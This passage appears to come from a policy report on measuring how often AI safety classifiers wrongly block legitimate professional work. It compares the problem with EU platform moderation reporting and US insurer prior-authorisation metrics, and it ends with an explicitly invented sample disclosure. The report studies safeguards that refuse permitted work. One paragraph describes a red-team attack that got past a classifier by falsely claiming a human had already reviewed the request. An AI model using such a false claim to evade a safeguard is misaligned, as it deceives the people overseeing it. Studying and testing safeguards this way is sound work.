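The company could instead publish ranges. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity has five bands, each meant to be several times more serious than the last. Block rates could have bands such as under 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10%, and over 10%. But a company that cut its rate from 9% to 2% would stay in the same band, while one that went from 10.5% to 9.5% would move down a band. An auditor with the exact figures could confirm the size of a change without publishing either rate.

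### Where the provider keeps no data

All these checks are harder when only the customer may read the requests. OpenAI excludes zero-retention customers' content from its abuse-monitoring logs. Under the system it previewed in August, its staff see only an alert's category and severity unless the customer shares more, for instance in an appeal. OpenAI could count these alerts, but it could judge whether an alert was correct only if the customer shared the details. Customers are most likely to do that when they think the alert was wrong.

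Anthropic accepts that a human reviewer helps clear false positives. But many of its business customers insist that the reviewer be one of their own employees, because the requests may contain privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. They would object to an outside panel for the same reason. The customer's staff could instead label a random sample and send back only the totals. An auditor could then check how the staff drew the sample, but not whether they labeled it fairly.

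Even where Anthropic keeps the text, few people can read it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that staff can't read the conversations by default, and that a small group of approved reviewers can open them only through a controlled route, for example after an automated system flags one. Blocked requests might qualify. Missed attacks are harder to sample because nothing flagged them. Outside judges would need the same approval and would usually have to finish before the text is deleted after 30 days.

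A company that can't read some of the requests it blocks can still report honestly how many of its blocks are mistakes, by giving a range. Suppose 40% of its blocks come from customers whose text nobody may see, and reviewers find that 30% of the other blocks are mistakes. The share of all blocks that are mistakes is then between 18%, if none of the unread blocks are mistakes, and 58%, if all of them are.

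- If none of the unread blocks were mistakes: 30% of 60%, or 18% of all blocks.
- If all of them were: 18% + 40%, or 58%.

The true share is between 18% and 58%. A company that published only the 30% figure would be assuming that customers with zero data retention encounter errors at the same rate as everyone else.

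## What public reporting rules require, and what they could require of AI companies

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires online platforms to publish how often they remove posts or suspend accounts, and how often they reverse those decisions. A US rule requires health insurers to publish the same figures for treatments they decide in advance not to cover. The first standardised reports under both rules came out in early 2026, and researchers have found similar problems in them.

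### Online platforms under the Digital Services Act

The DSA requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out what each report must contain:

- the accuracy, precision and recall of each automated system, and how the platform calculated them;
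- the number of complaints from users, how many decisions the platform upheld, reversed or partly reversed, and the median time to decide;
- the number of disputes that went to an outside body, their outcomes, and the share of the body's reversals that the platform carried out.

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, and recall is the share of rule-breaking content the system catches. Platforms with at least 45 million EU users must report every six months and give the accuracy figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages. Smaller platforms report yearly, and most small businesses are exempt. All reports use the same machine-readable template and stay online for at least five years. If a platform changes how it calculates a figure, it must explain the change.

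The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions in two years and that platforms reversed 30% of them. For the second half of 2025, Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calculates that the largest platforms wholly or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of 45.3 million complaints, or 39%. That excludes 17.8 million complaints to Google Search, which reported no outcomes. If those were included, the share could be anywhere from 28% to 56%.

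The accuracy figures are harder to use. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first standardised reports from eight social networks. The table gives some of the platforms' own figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
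| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Because most posts are harmless, Facebook can report 100% accuracy while missing half of the content that breaks its rules. Suppose a system checks a million posts, of which 100 break the rules, and removes 52 of those and two harmless ones. Its precision is 96% and its recall is 52%, but it classifies 99.995% of the posts correctly, which rounds to 100%. An AI company could report equally high accuracy for a classifier that blocks most legitimate security work, since security work is a small part of its traffic.

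The platforms may also have calculated these figures in different ways. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) that the DSA doesn't define accuracy. A platform could define it as the share of removals that weren't overturned on appeal, and raise its reported accuracy by granting fewer appeals. The three researchers work for Meta, which has to file these reports, but anyone can check this point against the regulation.

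Several platforms didn't follow the template. Four of the eight gave accuracy figures by language, but only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave the figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave none.

Trujillo and colleagues also checked the reported totals against a public EU database, to which platforms must send a record of each moderation decision. The totals should match for actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms of service. Facebook's differed by about 7%. LinkedIn reported 4.01 million actions but had about 150,000 in the database, and YouTube reported 29.95 million but had about 170,000. Different teams may have counted different things, so the gaps don't prove dishonesty, but nobody could have found them from the reports alone.

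The user counts that companies report can also be wrong. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. These counts determine which platforms face the strictest duties, and an AI company would need a similar count to calculate its block rate per user.

A common template solves only some of these problems. Platforms now report in the same format, and the European Commission says the volume of moderation decisions is now easy to compare across them, but some older contradictions remain. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) noted that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation but marked no decision in the database as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues found the same contradiction after the template took effect.

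### Health insurers and prior authorisation

Many US health insurers require prior authorisation, which means that a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving certain treatments. Insurers use it to avoid paying for unnecessary care, but it also delays or stops care that patients need. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the main public insurance programmes, issued a rule in 2024 that makes insurers in those programmes publish figures each year. CMS's *Prior Authorization Metrics Reporting* lists them:

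- all the services that need approval, apart from drugs;
- the percentage of requests approved and denied, with urgent and non-urgent requests separate;
- the percentage of appealed non-urgent requests that the insurer then approved;
- the percentage approved after the insurer extended its deadline;
- the mean and median time from receiving a request to deciding it.

Insurers had until 31 March 2026 to publish their figures for 2025. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), from the US health-policy research organisation KFF, collects the results from 14 large insurers that cover about 71 million people. The table covers non-urgent requests.

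| Programme | Requests denied | Appealed denials overturned | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage (private plans, mostly for older people) | 12% | 67% | 1 day |
| Medicaid managed care (people on low incomes) | 14% | 47% | 1 day |
| Federal marketplace (plans that individuals buy) | 18% | 43% | 0.9 days |

The rule requires percentages but not the numbers behind them, which makes insurers hard to compare. Counts are available for Medicare Advantage from an older reporting duty, and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) shows how much they matter. In 2024, UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance 4.2%, so UnitedHealth looks three times as strict. But Elevance required approval far more often:

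- UnitedHealth: 1.0 requests per member × 12.8% = 12.8 denials per 100 members.
- Elevance: 3.0 requests per member × 4.2% = 12.6 denials per 100 members.

Members of the two insurers therefore received almost the same number of denials, but Elevance's doctors had to file three times as many requests. An AI company could similarly lower its block rate by having its classifier check many more harmless requests and calculating the rate only from checked requests.

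Percentages without counts can't be combined correctly either. If UnitedHealth and Elevance had the same number of members, averaging their denial rates by membership would give 8.5%, but together they would have denied only 6.4% of all requests. KFF weighted its 2025 averages by membership, which may partly explain why it found a denial rate of 12% in Medicare Advantage for 2025 but 7.7% for 2024, when it could use counts.

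Other gaps make it even harder for patients to choose an insurer by its record. An insurer that reports 0% of appeals approved may have refused every appeal or received none. CMS's template is optional, and most insurers used their own format. Some gave times in hours and others in days. KFF couldn't find marketplace figures for CVS, which had 5% of that market.

CMS has started to close these gaps. In July 2026, it told insurers that figures aren't public if visitors can't reach them through a website's ordinary menus. It also said it expects counts, though it doesn't yet require them. CMS (2026) has proposed a rule that would require counts, add the number of requests still denied after appeal, and cover drugs. Insurers still wouldn't have to break the figures down by type of treatment, so a cancer patient couldn't find out how often an insurer denies chemotherapy.

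### Why successful appeals undercount mistakes

An insurer or an AI company can count successful appeals cheaply, because it already has the records. But most people who meet a refusal never appeal. KFF's figures for Medicare Advantage in 2024 show how much this matters:

- Requests denied in full or in part: 4.1 million.
- Denials appealed: 11.5% of those, or about 470,000.
- Denials overturned in full or in part: 80.7% of the appeals, or about 380,000.
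- Overturned denials as a share of all denials: 9.3%.

If every overturned denial was a mistake, at least 9.3% of denials were wrong. The true share could be as high as 98%, because nobody reviewed the 88.5% that patients and doctors didn't appeal. Applying the 80.7% success rate of appeals to those denials would be wrong, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case.

The true figure could be lower than 9.3%. Some appeals succeed because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time, and the insurer may have been right to refuse the original request.

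Individual reports have the same pattern. Select Health's *2025 MEDICARE-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics* lists 2,461 denials and 152 appeals, of which 147 succeeded. Because most denials were not appealed, neither the 97% success rate nor the count of 147 establishes how many denials were wrong.

Doctors' reasons for not appealing have little to do with whether the denial was right. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey, only one doctor in five always appealed. When asked why they didn't appeal, 67% said past experience made them expect to lose, 55% cited a lack of staff or time, and 53% said the patient couldn't wait. A security analyst dealing with an intruder in the network has the same reasons not to appeal when an AI safeguard blocks a request.

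The result of an appeal also depends on who decides it. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The US health department's inspector general has suggested, according to KFF, that this makes insurers review appeals more carefully. That could explain why Medicare Advantage insurers overturn more denials than insurers in the other two programmes. A high success rate may therefore reflect a good appeals process.

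Outside review can also find mistakes that an internal appeal missed. The DSA lets users take a dispute to a certified independent body, such as Appeals Centre Europe, which handles cases about Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and three other platforms. According to the European Commission, such bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. They reviewed only about 1,800 disputes, though, and users chose which ones to bring.

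Appeals are still useful as a minimum. Agarwal and colleagues show that a regulator can use them to catch a company missing its own target, without knowing who appeals or why. In their example, a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be mistakes. It removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 on appeal:

- Mistakes the platform has admitted: 47,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 4.7%.
- Mistakes the target allows: 3%, or 30,000.

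The platform met its target only if more than 36% of the reversals did not correct real mistakes, for instance because it restored some posts out of goodwill. Any unreported mistakes would make the result worse. The regulator must compare reversals with the removals they concern, since an appeal that succeeds in March may be about a post removed in January.

The test can show that a platform missed its target, but not that it met it. If the platform had reversed 10,000 removals, it might have met its target, or its users might have given up on appeals. The test also needs a target that the platform set in advance, which the DSA doesn't require.

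### Asking doctors about delay and abandoned treatment

Surveys can reach people who never appeal. The American Medical Association surveys 1,000 practising doctors every year and asks about delay and abandoned treatment in separate questions. For patients who need prior authorisation, it asks "how often does this process delay access to necessary care?", and doctors answer on a scale from "always" to "never".

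In the AMA's 2025 survey, 95% of doctors said prior authorisation delays care, and 79% said patients abandon treatment because of it. Each doctor's practice spent an average of 13 hours a week on 40 requests, or about 20 minutes on each.

These headline figures are percentages of doctors, not patients, so they are easy to misread. The AMA's more detailed 2024 results show how much each figure combines.

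| Answer | Prior authorisation delays care | Patients abandon treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 15% | 2% |
| Often | 42% | 20% |
| Sometimes | 36% | 60% |
| Headline figure | 93% | 82% |

Most of the 82% said only that patients "sometimes" abandon treatment, which could mean one patient a week or one a year. In a 2025 KFF poll of insured adults, 24% said that an insurer had delayed their care in the past two years, which is a large share but far below 95%.

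The AMA also has an interest in the result, since it represents doctors and campaigns to reduce prior authorisation. It drew its sample from an online panel and included only doctors who handle prior authorisation requests in a typical week. That restriction is reasonable for describing their workload, but it excludes doctors who seldom need approval. But the AMA publishes its questions and sampling method, so readers can judge these limits.

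The survey also measures time that the insurers' reports leave out. An insurer's median of one day covers only the time from receiving a request to deciding it. It excludes the 20 minutes of paperwork beforehand and any appeal afterwards. So insurers' reports of fast decisions and doctors' reports of long delays can both be true.

A survey about AI safeguards could copy the separate questions on delay and abandonment, but not the vague answers.

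### What AI rules ask for

Current AI rules mostly aim to prevent severe harm. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It also requires them to state any general restrictions on the use of a new model. A penetration tester could learn from such a statement that her work is restricted, but not how often the model blocks it.

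The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess severe risks and document their safeguards for EU regulators. Neither the code nor California's SB 53 appears to require companies to measure how much safeguards hinder legitimate users.

The US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government early access to leading models. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it, so it is unclear whether the framework covers legitimate users.

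Government testing has also concentrated on attacks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary tests by the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The two agencies looked for ways to get past the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. One attack got past a classifier completely by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the request. Another led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. The announcement mentions no test of how often the classifiers blocked harmless requests, or of whether the fixes made them do so more often.

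The two institutes are well placed to run such a test. Anthropic gave them the classifiers' scores and versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, and a paired comparison needs the same access. The institutes would only have to add a set of legitimate professional tasks and run them before and after each repair.

### A sample disclosure

The sample below shows what a rule could require an AI company to publish. The numbers are all invented and cover one model under one written policy for three months. Each interrupted session had one block. Like CMS's template, the disclosure gives both counts and percentages.

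| Line | Figure | Who supplies it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, set before the period | At most 25% of blocks on security professionals are mistakes | Company | Regulator, which holds a dated copy |
| Interventions, security professionals | 60,000 of 300,000 sessions (20%) | Company, from logs and a survey of users' occupations | Auditor with access to the logs |
| Interventions, biologists | 12,000 of 40,000 sessions (30%) | Same | Same |
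| Interventions, clinicians | 2,000 of 200,000 sessions (1%) | Same | Same |
| Interventions, programmers | 20,000 of 10,000,000 sessions (0.2%) | Same | Same |
| Added time, security tasks | None at the median; 30 minutes at the 95th percentile | Outside researchers, from a randomised trial | Other researchers, from the trial's data |
| Abandonment, legitimate security tasks | 15% of interrupted tasks; 10% of comparable uninterrupted ones | Company, from logs and follow-up questions | Auditor, who contacts some of the same users |
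| Access programme | 2,000 applicants; median wait 6 days; 200 still waiting | Company | Auditor, who asks a sample of applicants |
| Audited errors, 1,000 random blocks on security professionals | 300 mistakes; 450 intended blocks of legitimate work; 250 blocks of harmful requests | Panel of outside security professionals | Second panel, which judges some of the same blocks |
| Appeals against this period's security blocks | 3,000 decided; 1,800 in the user's favour | Company | Independent appeals body |
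| Misuse caught | 940 of 1,000 test attacks (94%) | Government institute | Another testing team |

The combined rate, 0.9% of sessions, would hide how often the safeguards interrupt biologists.

Scaling the panel's results up to all 60,000 blocks on security professionals gives about 18,000 mistakes and another 27,000 blocks that stopped legitimate work on purpose. Successful appeals account for only 1,800, a tenth of the mistakes. Excess abandonment was 5% of the 45,000 blocked legitimate tasks, so the safeguards caused professionals to give up about 2,250 tasks.

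The company missed its target. The panel found that 30% of the blocks were mistakes, and the margin of error for a sample of 1,000 is about 3 percentage points, so the true share is very probably above 25%. The appeals alone wouldn't have revealed this, because 1,800 is only 3% of the blocks.

A company that has to publish a target may choose one it can't miss. Agarwal and colleagues suggest requiring it to publish the target its managers use and to explain any change. The misuse line would help expose a company that met its target just by blocking less.

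A company could produce some of these lines almost immediately because it already has records of interventions, access waits and appeals, although sorting them by occupation would take a survey. The trial and the panel need outside experts and would cost more, so a regulator could require them once a year and only from the largest companies, much as the DSA demands more from the largest platforms. The regulator could also limit them to occupations with enough blocks to give a reliable result.

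The breakdown by type of work is worth the extra effort because it shows which restrictions to change. KFF describes how Massachusetts made insurers report prior authorisation by type of treatment in 2025. The state found that insurers approved nearly all requests for some treatments, such as physical therapy, and then banned prior authorisation for many of them. An AI company could similarly use its panel's results to stop blocking tasks that are almost always legitimate, provided the rare harmful request couldn't do much damage.
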